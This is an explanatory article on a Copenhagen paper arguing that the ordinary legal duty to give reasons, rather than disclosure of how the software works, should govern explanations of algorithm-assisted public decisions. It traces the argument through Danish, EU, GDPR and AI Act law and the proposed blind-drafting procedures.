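# "What's in the Box?" by Henrik Palmer Olsen and co-authors: the duty to give reasons as the standard for explaining algorithmic decisions in public administration

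## The article and the duty to give reasons

*What's in the Box?* (2019) is an article on administrative law by Henrik Palmer Olsen, Jacob Livingston Slosser, Thomas Troels Hildebrandt and Cornelius Wiesener, three legal scholars and a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen. The article argues that when software has helped to decide a citizen's case, the public authority still owes the citizen the legal and factual grounds of the decision, as it always has, but not an account of how the software works.

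"What's in the Box?" uses the term algorithmic decision-making (ADM) for the use of software to prepare or make decisions. The software ranges from fixed rules written by experts to machine learning. Some of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how an input leads to an output.

iCourts, a research centre on international courts at the Copenhagen law faculty, issued *What's in the Box?* in June 2019 as Working Paper 162. Olsen was then professor of jurisprudence, Hildebrandt was professor of software engineering, and Slosser and Wiesener were postdoctoral fellows in law. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt produced a revised preprint without Wiesener in April 2020. Cambridge University Press published their text in November 2021 as chapter 11 of *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* (Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt, 2021). The chapter has no section on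 how the different kinds of software work and shortens the survey of national laws, and it refers readers to the working paper for both.

Both versions start from three fears about ADM in government, adapted from Lee Bygrave's commentary on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The first is loss of control. Officials may defer to the machine so completely that they merely rubber-stamp its decisions, and nobody answers for them. The second is loss of dignity. A person who could once explain their situation to another human being is reduced to a few data points such as age, marital status, residence and income. The third is bad data, which Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt call the argument of contamination. A system that learns from flawed records may profile people falsely or discriminate against them, and may then reinforce its own errors.

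Olsen and his co-authors accept that these fears have some basis. They criticize the usual response, which is to issue many ethical guidelines that are not binding and give little concrete guidance, when administrative law already contains an enforceable duty to give reasons. They promise less on bad data than on the other two points, since a footnote in both versions sets aside the question of how to ensure clean data as a separate issue.

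### Parent A and three kinds of software

The running example is Parent A, who cares at home for an ill child and asks the municipality to compensate for the lost earnings. Under section 42 of the Danish Social Services Act, municipalities had to compensate people maintaining a child under 18 at home if the child had a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness. Care at home had to be a necessary consequence of the child's condition, and it had to be most expedient for the mother or father to provide it. The municipality refuses the request because the child's illness is not serious within the meaning of the statute.

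The rule has since moved to another act. Since 1 January 2024 it has stood in section 87 of the Children's Act (*barnets lov*), with the same substance, as the Danish National Board of Appeal notes in Ankestyrelsen's *Handicapsagsbarometret 2025* (2025), a national survey of municipal casework. (Ankestyrelsen is the Board's Danish name.)

The English translation quoted in "What's in the Box?" reads as if any one of the three adjectives were enough, but Danish practice is stricter. Ankestyrelsen's *Juridisk serviceeftersyn om personkredsen for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste* (2025), a review of decisions on who qualifies, reproduces the Board's guidance that the illness must be both long-term and serious. Long-term normally means a year or more, and serious means that the illness has grave consequences in daily life. In decision C-25-02, a real case close to Parent A's, Ankestyrelsen refused compensation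 to the mother of a premature baby. Premature babies run a higher risk of complications from infections, and some months at home after maternity leave were sensible for this baby, but nobody had established a serious chronic or long-term illness.

A rule-based system, which computer scientists in the 1970s called an expert system, would handle such an application by applying rules that experts have written. Olsen and colleagues imagine a table of illnesses that count as serious, chronic or long-term, and a rule that a statement from a family doctor or hospital serves as proof. If the illness is not in the table, another rule makes the outcome depend on the statement. Anyone can read these rules and see which one led to the application's rejection, but somebody has to revise the table as new illnesses and treatments appear.

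A decision tree can end up with the same questions, but here an algorithm may choose them. It uses a training set of example cases with their correct outcomes to find questions that sort the cases into those outcomes. The crudest method would approve a case only if an identical one had been approved before, and it would wrongly reject every new combination of facts. Practical algorithms therefore rely on a limited number of features, such as the name of the illness or a letter from the hospital. The first question in the paper's tree is whether the table lists the illness as critical, not critical or unknown. If it is listed as critical or not critical, no further question is needed. If it is unknown, the classification depends on whether a doctor or hospital has stated in a letter that the illness is critical. Parent A could still trace these steps on paper.

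A question that sorts the training cases well may have no place in law. The algorithm might use the parent's gender or income. "What's in the Box?" suggests it might even use a characteristic way of punctuating the case notes. A random forest makes the path harder to trace because it builds many trees from randomly selected features and can take a majority vote among them. The article compares it to a group of caseworkers who each attend to different aspects of the file.

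In a neural network, the input units hold the features of the case, and every connection to the next layer carries a weight. A unit in that layer combines the weighted values that reach it and passes a value on if the result crosses a threshold. After one or more of these hidden layers, an output unit classifies the case as serious or not. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. Such a network can pick up patterns that no expert wrote down, but it has no questions to trace, and Parent A would learn nothing about the Social Services Act from a printout of its weights.

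These sketches make the legal question look easier than it is. The decision depends on how the condition affects the child's daily life, and Ankestyrelsen found municipalities wrongly citing the diagnosis alone. Caseworkers normally assess a child's condition with medication, but they must disregard the treatment if stopping it would be acutely life-threatening or would soon cause substantial and lasting impairment. A municipality that decided cases from a table of illnesses would probably also break the Danish ban on fixed rules that prevent individual assessment. The example still works because the article needs a decision in which somebody applies an open legal term to the facts of one family, and the real rule is more open than the article's version.

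### What the duty is for

The duty to give reasons legally requires a public authority to tell a person the legal and factual grounds for a decision that affects them. Danish lawyers call this statement *begrundelse*, Germans *Begründung* and the French *motivation*. Drawing on the German scholar Uwe Kischel, Olsen and colleagues trace the duty to the right to go to court. Parent A cannot effectively contest a refusal without knowing the grounds for it, and a judge needs the same information to examine whether the refusal was lawful.

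Over time the duty acquired other purposes. An official who has to write down reasons must check the facts against the statute, and may notice that the case is weak before sending the letter. "What's in the Box?" calls this self-control. Written reasons also document the decision, so that superiors can check it and later caseworkers can treat similar families alike, and they help the public accept what the administration does. People often confuse the duty to give reasons with freedom of information, which is a separate right with its own procedures.

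In Parent A's case, the letter would name the provision, state the main facts about the child, and explain how the authority applied the provision to those facts, including any interpretation or discretion that mattered to the decision. This explanation is the part a parent can dispute. For instance, if the municipality used a list of qualifying diagnoses, it would explain how the child's illness differs from those on the list.

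### Danish law

The Danish Public Administration Act, in force since 1987, deals with reasons in sections 22 to 24. Section 22 attaches the duty to written decisions, except those that give the applicant everything they asked for. Under section 23, a person who has received an unfavourable decision orally can demand written reasons. Section 24 governs the content, and it has three elements:

1. The authority must refer to the legal rules it applied. Naming the statute as a whole is not enough; the specific provision must be clear.
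2. Where the rules leave the authority discretion, it must state the main considerations that decided how it used that discretion.
3. It must give the facts that had considerable influence on the outcome.

The reasons must also cover the whole decision and be truthful. In the working paper, truthfulness means setting out the grounds that "led to" the decision. The chapter has "support" instead of "led to", a small change that bears on whether the stated reasons have to be the real ones.

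The explanation need not be long. Olsen and colleagues report, based on an overview from the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Danish authorities, that an authority may simply state that a factual condition, such as a doctor's certificate, is missing, and may use standard wording for recurring cases. They found no general measure of how deep or broad an explanation must be, but add that the law always requires some concrete link to the circumstances of the case.

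Two cases in which the Ombudsman criticised an authority help show when reasons are inadequate. In the first, from 2012, a couple with cerebral palsy had been refused fertility treatment. According to the working paper, the refusal gave no reasons, and the Ombudsman held that it should have mentioned the couple's condition and its effect on their ability to care for a child. The Ombudsman's own summary, *Afslag på behandling med kunstig befrugtning til handicappet par* (Ombudsmanden, 2012), differs slightly. It says the clinic's consultant had given a ground, reasonable doubt about the couple's ability to provide the necessary care, and the Board of Appeal had upheld the refusal. The Ombudsman asked both of them to account for the basis of their decisions and expand their reasons. The Board gave the facts behind the consultant's conclusion only after that request, explaining that the couple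 would need help with the child's physical care.

The other case concerned a man whose municipality had been compensating him for lost salary while he was too ill to work, based on a health declaration from his doctor. When he applied for an extension, the municipality refused, citing a new declaration from the doctor who had examined him, but did not explain which part of it had led to the refusal. The Ombudsman found this insufficient because the municipality should have specified how the second declaration differed from the first and why the difference justified refusing the extension.

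Danish authorities often fall short of these requirements. For the 2025 survey, Ankestyrelsen examined 385 lost-earnings decisions from all 98 municipalities, none of which had been appealed. Of these, 250 needed reasons, and in 85 of them (34 per cent) the reasons were defective. The most common fault, in 30 decisions, was an inadequate description of the decisive facts. In another 21, the municipality had not properly stated the main considerations behind its discretion. Ankestyrelsen would have set aside or changed 49 of the 85 on appeal, though most of those 49 also rested on too little information. It cautions that the 250 decisions may not represent every municipality. In its smaller review of who qualifies, which is the question in Parent A's case, Ankestyrelsen found defective reasons in 13 of 22 full or partial refusals from six municipalities. "What's in the Box?" would therefore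 hold machines to a legal standard that human officials in this field regularly fail to meet.

### Other European systems

German law comes closest to the Danish model. Section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG) of 1976 requires the essential factual and legal reasons for every written or electronic decision, a duty underpinned by the constitutional right to a legal remedy. An authority with discretion should also disclose the standard it applies in similar cases and any departure from it. German courts and scholars widely accept that wider discretion requires more detailed reasons. One of the exceptions to the duty is awkward for the article's argument because it covers decisions that authorities issue in large numbers or automatically. Olsen and colleagues join Kischel in criticising this exception because standardised reasons would place no extra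 burden on a computerised office. They also note that individual and specific cases, such as asylum claims, always need reasons.

In France, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews the constitutionality of laws, held in 2004 that the constitution does not by itself oblige authorities to give reasons unless they impose a punishment. However, a 1979 law and the 2016 code on relations between the public and the administration require a written statement of the legal and factual considerations, though generally only for unfavourable decisions. Authorities can also avoid giving this statement by invoking state secrets and similar interests.

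In the United Kingdom the courts have developed the duty case by case. In *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving life sentences, Lord Mustill said in the House of Lords that the law recognised no general duty to give reasons, but that a court could imply one in appropriate circumstances. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a planning case, the Supreme Court added that the content of the duty "should not in principle turn on differences in the procedures" behind the decision. This sentence supports the argument of "What's in the Box?", but the judges had different human procedures in mind, and the extension to machines is the paper's own.

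In European Union law, the duty to give reasons is part of a fundamental right, the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It binds mainly the EU's own institutions, though according to Olsen and colleagues the same rule applies to member states when they implement EU law. The reasons must contain the considerations of fact and law that determined the decision, and again they must be fuller where discretion is greater. The detail required also depends on the circumstances. The EU's General Court had annulled an asset freeze, which followed the political crisis in Côte d'Ivoire, because the Council had given too few reasons. In *Bamba* (2012) the Court of Justice reversed that ruling because the person concerned could be expected to know the general context.

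The European Convention on Human Rights contains no express right to an explanation of administrative decisions. "What's in the Box?" derives one from Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which the European Court of Human Rights has applied to many disputes over welfare benefits. Under the principle of equality of arms, each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case. In *Hentrich v France* (1994), the tax authorities had used a power to take over land that Mrs Hentrich had bought, and the Court found their reasons "too summary and general" for her to mount a reasoned challenge.

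"What's in the Box?" draws a common minimum from these legal systems. The authority must give the essential facts and the legal grounds, and connect them closely enough that the person can contest the result. The more discretion it has, the more it must explain. Parent A's municipality might have to say that no doctor's note describes the illness as serious, that it has not treated similar diagnoses as serious before, or that it gave certain factors particular weight. Olsen and colleagues consider this threshold robust enough for most forms of ADM without anyone opening the black box. This minimum concerns the content of reasons, and the survey shows less agreement about when an authority must give them. A French authority can usually grant an application without giving reasons, and a British one may owe none unless a statute or a court requires them.

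## The argument for one standard for people and machines

None of these legal systems makes an explanation of the software part of the duty to give reasons, and Olsen and colleagues do not regard this as a gap. They distinguish a legal explanation, which connects the facts of a case to the law and so justifies the decision, from a causal explanation, which is an account of the process that produced the decision, whether in a brain or in a program. Disclosure of an algorithm's inner calculations, which they call mathematical transparency, is a causal explanation. Their argument runs in five steps:

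1. The duty to give reasons requires a legal explanation.
2. The duty does not require a causal explanation of human decisions. No authority has to describe the neural activity of its caseworkers, or their education, training and life history, although all of these may have influenced the outcome.
3. The weights in a machine-learning system are like the caseworker's neurons and biography. They belong to the process behind the decision.
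4. Disclosing the weights would not show how the decision follows from the law. However accurate the disclosure was, it would not satisfy the duty.
5. The existing duty therefore applies unchanged. The authority remains fully responsible for the decision, however it was produced, and must be able to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

The last step is what Olsen and colleagues call the human standard, which holds explanations of machine-aided decisions to the same standard the law sets for human officials. The working paper compares the official to a professional translator who starts from a Google Translate draft. The algorithm behind the draft is secret, but this does not make the finished translation any worse, because what matters is the quality of the final text.

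The 2021 chapter states the fourth step more cautiously than the 2019 working paper. The working paper treats information about the algorithm's calculations as irrelevant to the duty to give reasons, while the chapter says it "can be" irrelevant and makes an exception for systems in which somebody has explicitly coded the legal reasoning. If such a system rejects Parent A's application because the illness is missing from a table and no doctor has vouched for it, the rule it applied is both the cause of the rejection and a large part of the legal reason for it. The causal and legal explanations differ mainly in systems that learn from past cases.

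### Two letters to Parent A

Suppose a municipality relied partly on a very small network, with numbers invented for this example, when it refused Parent A's application. The network multiplies three inputs by their weights, adds the results, and classifies the illness as serious if the total reaches 1. If it disclosed only this calculation, the municipality would write that the weights were 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4, that each input was 1, and that the total of 0.8 was too low. Parent A could check the addition, but an appeal board could not tell from the numbers whether the refusal was lawful.

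A usable letter would name the provision and explain that the illness is long-term but not serious. The municipality might add that, according to the hospital, the child attends school normally and needs treatment once a month, so the illness does not have grave consequences in daily life. Parent A could then respond that the hospital's letter is out of date, or that the child misses half of every school week. Olsen and colleagues remark that an account of the system's inner workings would satisfy Parent A no more than a biologist's account of the caseworker's brain.

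### The limits of the claim

In the chapter, Olsen and colleagues confine their critique mainly to a small set of decisions that officials prepare in writing with the help of past cases, in fields where many similar cases arise and earlier practice carries weight. Their examples include land use, consumer complaints, public procurement and certain benefits. Both the chapter and the working paper concentrate on hybrid systems, in which software writes a draft and a person decides. Full automation worked only for simple casework in 2019, so the working paper leaves it to later studies.

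Olsen and his co-authors also support research into making algorithms more transparent, but they object to treating transparency as a condition that an authority must meet before it may use ADM. They describe transparency as desirable for general trust in AI but unnecessary for meeting the duty to give reasons.

Olsen and his co-authors still say that legal reasons are what protect citizens, even with "the blackest of boxes". This is hard to reconcile with their footnote siding with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin urges people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. An authority that followed her advice would not use the network in Parent A's case.

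The versions also differ on what a citizen may ask for. In the working paper, Olsen and colleagues write that recipients cannot demand insight into the computations of caseworkers, "human or robotic", because such insight is not legally relevant. In footnote 55 of the chapter, they call this a separate question that they do not seek to answer. They add that people may have many reasons for requesting an explanation, and that some simply want a different outcome.

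### Human opacity

In *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019), the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe distinguishes how an ADM system reached a conclusion from why it did so, and finds both hard to establish. Olsen and colleagues reply in footnote 23 of the chapter that these are the wrong questions. They argue that we can never know why the system reached its conclusion, even when only people are involved, but we can judge whether the explanation was "sufficiently accurate and sufficient" under the duty to give reasons.

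This reply works against anyone who expects certainty about what happened in a decision-maker's head, but less well against the Danish statute, which requires the authority to state the facts that had considerable influence on the outcome. An authority can hardly do so truthfully without some idea of why it reached its decision. An explanation also has to describe something accurately, and Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi later objected that stated reasons must be the real ones.

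John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and colleagues had made a similar comparison in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They argue that calls for transparency often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, without describing how their brains work, and they are often unreliable judges of their own motives. They conclude that algorithmic decisions should be explained at the same level. Their argument is philosophical and concerns what anyone can reasonably demand. "What's in the Box?" adds that the law already requires officials to give explanations of this kind.

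However, a double standard can also be removed by raising the lower standard. "What's in the Box?" objects to extra requirements that would apply to ADM "and not across all decision makers", which leaves room for stricter rules that bind everyone. Ankestyrelsen often found defective reasons in municipal decisions, which is an argument for such rules.

### Why machines might need duties of their own

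The invented network can also support the opposing argument. Suppose its inputs are a hospital letter, an expected duration of more than a year, and an above-average household income, and that income has the negative weight. Without the income input, the total would have been 1.2 and the network would have classified the illness as serious. Income therefore changed the result, although it has no bearing on how serious an illness is.

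An official who found the draft refusal plausible would still send Parent A the well-reasoned letter about school and monthly treatment. Parent A might win an appeal by showing that the consequences are grave, but would never learn about the income input. In a borderline case, where a competent official could defend either outcome, the appeal might fail even though income had decided the outcome.

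Olsen and colleagues could answer that a caseworker may also be prejudiced against well-off parents and still write an impeccable letter. That is true, but a caseworker's prejudice affects one caseload, while the network would weigh income the same way for every family in the municipality. The network is also far easier to test. Even if nobody can interpret its weights, a technician can change only the income and run the case again, which nobody can do with a caseworker. The comparison with the brain shows that a full causal account would be useless to Parent A, but that is no reason to withhold a short and useful one.

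The working paper partly supports this view. Drawing on the legal scholar Marion Oswald, Olsen and colleagues list points that a citizen could attack on appeal, such as the relevance of an input, the factors a model leaves out, and its past performance. They take this as a sign that an algorithm's real reasons may be harder to hide than a person's. But Parent A cannot attack an input or an error rate without knowing about it, and ordinary legal reasons need not mention either. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) likewise complains that when obscure algorithms are used in credit, insurance, housing and employment, consumers who cannot see why a decision was taken cannot challenge it if it is wrong or discriminatory.

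### The GDPR and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European legislators have created several duties for automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public authority would normally need to rely on the last exception. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

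Olsen and colleagues criticise this regime because, they say, it relies on audits by data protection authorities, which they consider neither effective nor efficient. They prefer administrative law because its demands grow with the seriousness of the decision. In the chapter, they call it misplaced to focus on the process instead of the consequences. However, Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, so it depends on both. In 2019 they correctly noted that there was no consensus on whether "logic" referred to how a system decides or why.

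The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet supplied a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because it showed very good credit standing, while Dun & Bradstreet had actually profiled the customer as unable to pay that amount. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose, among other things, the customer's data, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to each factor.

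The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and its result. The controller (the organisation responsible for the data processing) must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a controller claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

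The Court agrees with Olsen and colleagues that a bare list of weights would not be an adequate explanation, under the GDPR or the Danish statute. But a letter that gave good legal reasons without explaining the software would also fail. "What's in the Box?" tends to present causal explanation as all or nothing, down to neurons and electronic circuits, whereas the Court requires a brief causal account in plain language. For Parent A, much of that account could be given in one sentence saying that the system would have classified the illness as serious if the household income had been lower.

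The Copenhagen proposals might fall outside this ruling, since an official signs every decision and Article 22 covers only fully automated ones. Olsen and colleagues count this among the advantages of a hybrid system. But in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) the Court of Justice had treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a company draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22 if the official nearly always follows the machine's draft.

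### France, Germany and the AI Act

French law goes further for public authorities. Article L311-3-1 of the 2016 code, which Olsen and colleagues quote in the working paper, applies to individual decisions based on algorithmic processing and does not contain the word "solely". The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm. On request, it must also supply the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it carried out the processing, unless this would reveal a protected secret. This duty is hard to reconcile with the working paper's statement that recipients cannot demand insight into the computations. In 2019 few French authorities complied. From July 2020, non-compliance was to invalidate only fully automated decisions.

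Germany restricts full automation rather than requiring more explanation. According to the working paper, section 35a VwVfG, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if further legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of appreciation. Similar provisions cover tax and social welfare. Olsen and colleagues see good policy reasons against such a strict ban, although their own hybrid systems would comply with it because a person makes the decision.

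The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, also contains a right to an explanation. Article 86, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, so Parent A's case could qualify even if a caseworker made the final decision. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have little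 practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The Austrian social affairs ministry's consumer manual, Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still governs it (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), and formally it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a municipality could argue that Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027. Older systems fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly,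 although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### A second layer

None of these rules alters what counts as an adequate legal reason, so the account of the existing duty in "What's in the Box?" still holds. The GDPR, the French code and Article 86 add requirements to give information about the software, while the duty to give reasons continues to apply. Article 86 covers both the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck, in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022), likewise examine the general duty to give reasons and the GDPR's requirements as two sets of rules that apply to an authority when it automates.

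In 2019, the law already contained higher standards for machines, including the French and EU rules that the working paper describes. The claim that machines need no duties of their own is therefore wrong as a description of the law. Yet Olsen and colleagues write in the working paper that arguments for a higher standard "will not be valid" because they would introduce a standard different from the current law. They even rely on such standards when they discuss the fully automated black box, where they note that rules on information and consent would at least let Parent A know what information the system considers. The chapter omits the sentence about validity and calls additional requirements unnecessary, which is a judgement about policy.

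The strongest policy argument for the human standard is that new duties to explain algorithms should not replace the existing duty to give reasons. If the municipality told Parent A only that a longer illness would have led to a different result, Parent A would learn something true about the software, but not which provision the municipality had applied or why it interpreted "serious" as it did.

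## The proposed drafting procedures and the administrative Turing test

A municipality that accepts the human standard still has to keep its machine drafts up to that standard over time. Olsen and colleagues expect this to be difficult because a model that learns from past decisions also reproduces them. Suppose doctors start to diagnose a new illness and caseworkers come to accept it as serious. Practice under the statute would change, but the model would keep drafting refusals because every similar case in its training data had been refused.

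Retraining may not help. If officials sign most machine drafts with few changes and the municipality adds those decisions to the training data, the model learns from its own output in a feedback loop. If the municipality stops training after the first round, the model depends on an ever older set of cases, which the 2021 chapter calls a "freezing of time".

Olsen and colleagues rely on people to supply the missing context. They write that caseworkers respond to resource allocation, policy signals, and social and economic change, even where no statute or precedent mentions these factors. Experiments offer some support for this contrast between people and language models. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which language models tended to follow the law and disregard everything else, while judges were more likely than students to favour a sympathetic defendant and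 less influenced by precedent. In a later experiment, judges again paid little attention to the law, though sympathy did not sway them either.

These results also show why human context has drawbacks as well as benefits. A caseworker who refuses Parent A because the budget is tight is taking resource allocation into account, but the statute does not make the budget a condition. If the official signs the refusal, the model will learn from it.

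The technical problem has also become smaller since 2021, because an authority can now give a language model new guidance or a recent appeal decision along with the case, without retraining the model. This does not help when practice changes before anyone has written the change down.

### Splitting the caseload

In the first procedure, the authority randomly divides its cases between software and caseworkers, who draft the decisions. The working paper suggests that software should draft 80 per cent of them. A person then finalises and signs every draft. This is a caseworker in the working paper and a senior civil servant, such as a head of office, in the chapter. The authority pools all the signed decisions and regularly updates the model with them.

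The human track exists to supply decisions that people have written from scratch. Olsen and colleagues add in the working paper that caseworkers who understand this role may take more care to keep decisions in line with current conditions. Parent A would not know which track produced the letter, but could still challenge the reasons in it.

### Comparing two drafts blind

The other procedure is the administrative Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge types questions to a person and a machine in separate rooms. If the judge cannot tell which answers come from the machine, it has shown an ability to think. The administrative version works as follows:

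1. A caseworker and the software each draft a decision in the same case. The working paper suggests doing this for 10 per cent of all cases.
2. Both use a standard format, so that the style does not reveal who wrote which draft.
3. A senior official, who does not know the source of either draft, chooses the one that decides the case more convincingly and explains it satisfactorily to the citizen.
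4. The official finalises and signs the decision, which then joins the training data.

An authority can use either procedure alone or combine them. The chapter drops the percentages, so the blind comparison could cover every case. If it did, a caseworker would still have to draft every decision, and the software would save no drafting time.

### An authority with 10,000 cases a year

The split alone would give such an authority 8,000 machine drafts and 2,000 human ones. Suppose it also sets aside 1,000 cases for blind comparison and splits the other 9,000 as before. The software would write 8,200 drafts and caseworkers 2,800, so the authority would produce 11,000 drafts for 10,000 decisions. Caseworkers would write 800 more drafts than under the split alone, and officials would read 1,000 more. At two hours a draft, the extra writing would take 1,600 hours, or roughly one caseworker's working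 year.

In return, the authority learns how often officials prefer the machine's draft. If they choose it in about half of the 1,000 pairs, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. A result of 520 out of 1,000 would therefore be consistent with no preference. For a group of 50 cases, the margin is about 14 points. If one head of office judges all 1,000 pairs, the result mainly reflects that person's preferences.

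Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 applications concern the newly recognised illness. Under the split alone, about 40 would go to the software, which would draft refusals, and 10 to caseworkers, who would draft approvals. If officials signed everything as drafted, whether a family received compensation would depend on where its application was randomly sent, and the training data would gain four refusals for every approval. Officials would have to overturn at least 16 of the 40 refusals before approvals became the majority.

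The blind comparison deals with this better. It would include about five of the 50 cases, and in each the official would see a refusal next to an approval. Even one such pair could alert the authority that its practice had changed.

### Recognising a machine and preferring its draft

Both versions of "What's in the Box?" state in their introductions that the test allows machine decisions only when a person cannot immediately tell them from human ones. In the procedure itself, however, the official judges which draft is more convincing and never has to guess who wrote it. These two criteria can give opposite results.

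For instance, an official might recognise the machine draft in 950 of 1,000 pairs because it always sets out the medical evidence in the same order, but still prefer it in 700. The software would then fail the test described in the introduction but do very well in the procedure. Two drafts might also be impossible to tell apart because both only repeat the statute and say that the illness is not serious.

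The standard format hides the style of the drafts. This makes the comparison fairer if the authority wants to know which draft is better, but it makes the test easier to pass if the authority wants to know whether anyone can recognise the machine's draft.

Preference is the more useful criterion, but it only compares the two drafts, whereas the duty to give reasons sets a minimum that every decision must meet. Danish caseworkers often miss that minimum in lost-earnings cases, so software could match them and still produce many unlawful letters. The official should therefore also record whether each draft meets the legal minimum, and be free to reject both.

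### Which errors would come to light

Poor prose is the easiest fault to notice in either procedure. A legal error is harder to find in the split caseload, where the official has no second draft for comparison. A blind pair helps if the drafts disagree, for example if an illness must be both long-term and serious under one draft, while either is enough under the other. Comparing the drafts doesn't reveal a mistake that both contain.

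The same is true of a bias that the software has learned from the caseworkers. If only the software is biased, however, the random split can reveal more than the blind comparison. Because cases are assigned at random, the authority can compare the refusal rates in the 8,000 machine drafts and the 2,000 human ones before anyone edits them. A gap of more than about 2.5 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The authority could then repeat the comparison for families with high incomes and might find that the software penalises them. The working paper briefly mentions statistical modelling as an alternative to a human arbiter but does not develop the idea.

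Neither procedure is likely to catch missing facts. If the hospital's latest letter never reached the file, the official would choose between two well-argued drafts, one by the caseworker and one by the software, that both left it out. A caseworker might telephone Parent A to ask, but the proposal does not specify whether the drafters may make their own enquiries. This is a serious limitation, because too little information was also a common fault in the decisions that the Danish appeal board would have set aside or changed.

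### Rubber stamps

Olsen and colleagues present the blind comparison as an answer to the fear that officials will sign whatever the machine proposes. The authority can check the machine's work against the human drafts, and an official who doesn't know which draft the machine wrote cannot defer to it. In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt call this feature "author blindness".

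A recent experiment suggests that hiding the author of a decision can help reviewers correct its errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork that already had a wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. All the teachers could see which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, which is the closest to a wrongful refusal, the work deserved 8 out of 10 but had received 5. The teachers' revised grades were 22 per cent further from the correct one under the AI label. Only the label differed between the two groups, and author blindness would remove it.

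However, people can follow bad advice for reasons that have little to do with its label. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions each on the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 per cent.

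The chatbots' suggestions raised average accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent. But on questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, seeing one lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points from the 38 per cent achieved without help. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers could hardly tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones, as the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also ignored good advice, scoring only 65 per cent on hard questions even with a perfect chatbot.

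These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and a senior official should know the rules better than they do. Still, hiding who wrote the suggestions would not have helped the caseworkers identify the wrong ones. A second draft might have helped them see that there was a decision to make.

Most decisions would have only one draft. Under the 80/20 split, the official sees one draft at a time and, even without a label, could assume that the software wrote it and be right four times out of five. Officials do not defer to every machine output, though. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores. A finished draft with a definite outcome may be harder to ignore than a mid-range score.

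### The 2023 version

In 2023, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, turned the two procedures into a plan for introducing automation gradually. They doubt that a person in the loop makes good decisions any more likely, because people override machines wrongly as well as follow them blindly. Their "cooperative approach" has an algorithmic track, a manual track, and a third track in which a blind evaluator chooses between drafts from both. The authority would introduce them in four phases:

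1. It standardises the format and language of the drafts and checks the data, mostly by hand.
2. The software drafts decisions and learns which drafts people prefer, but only manual decisions go out to citizens.
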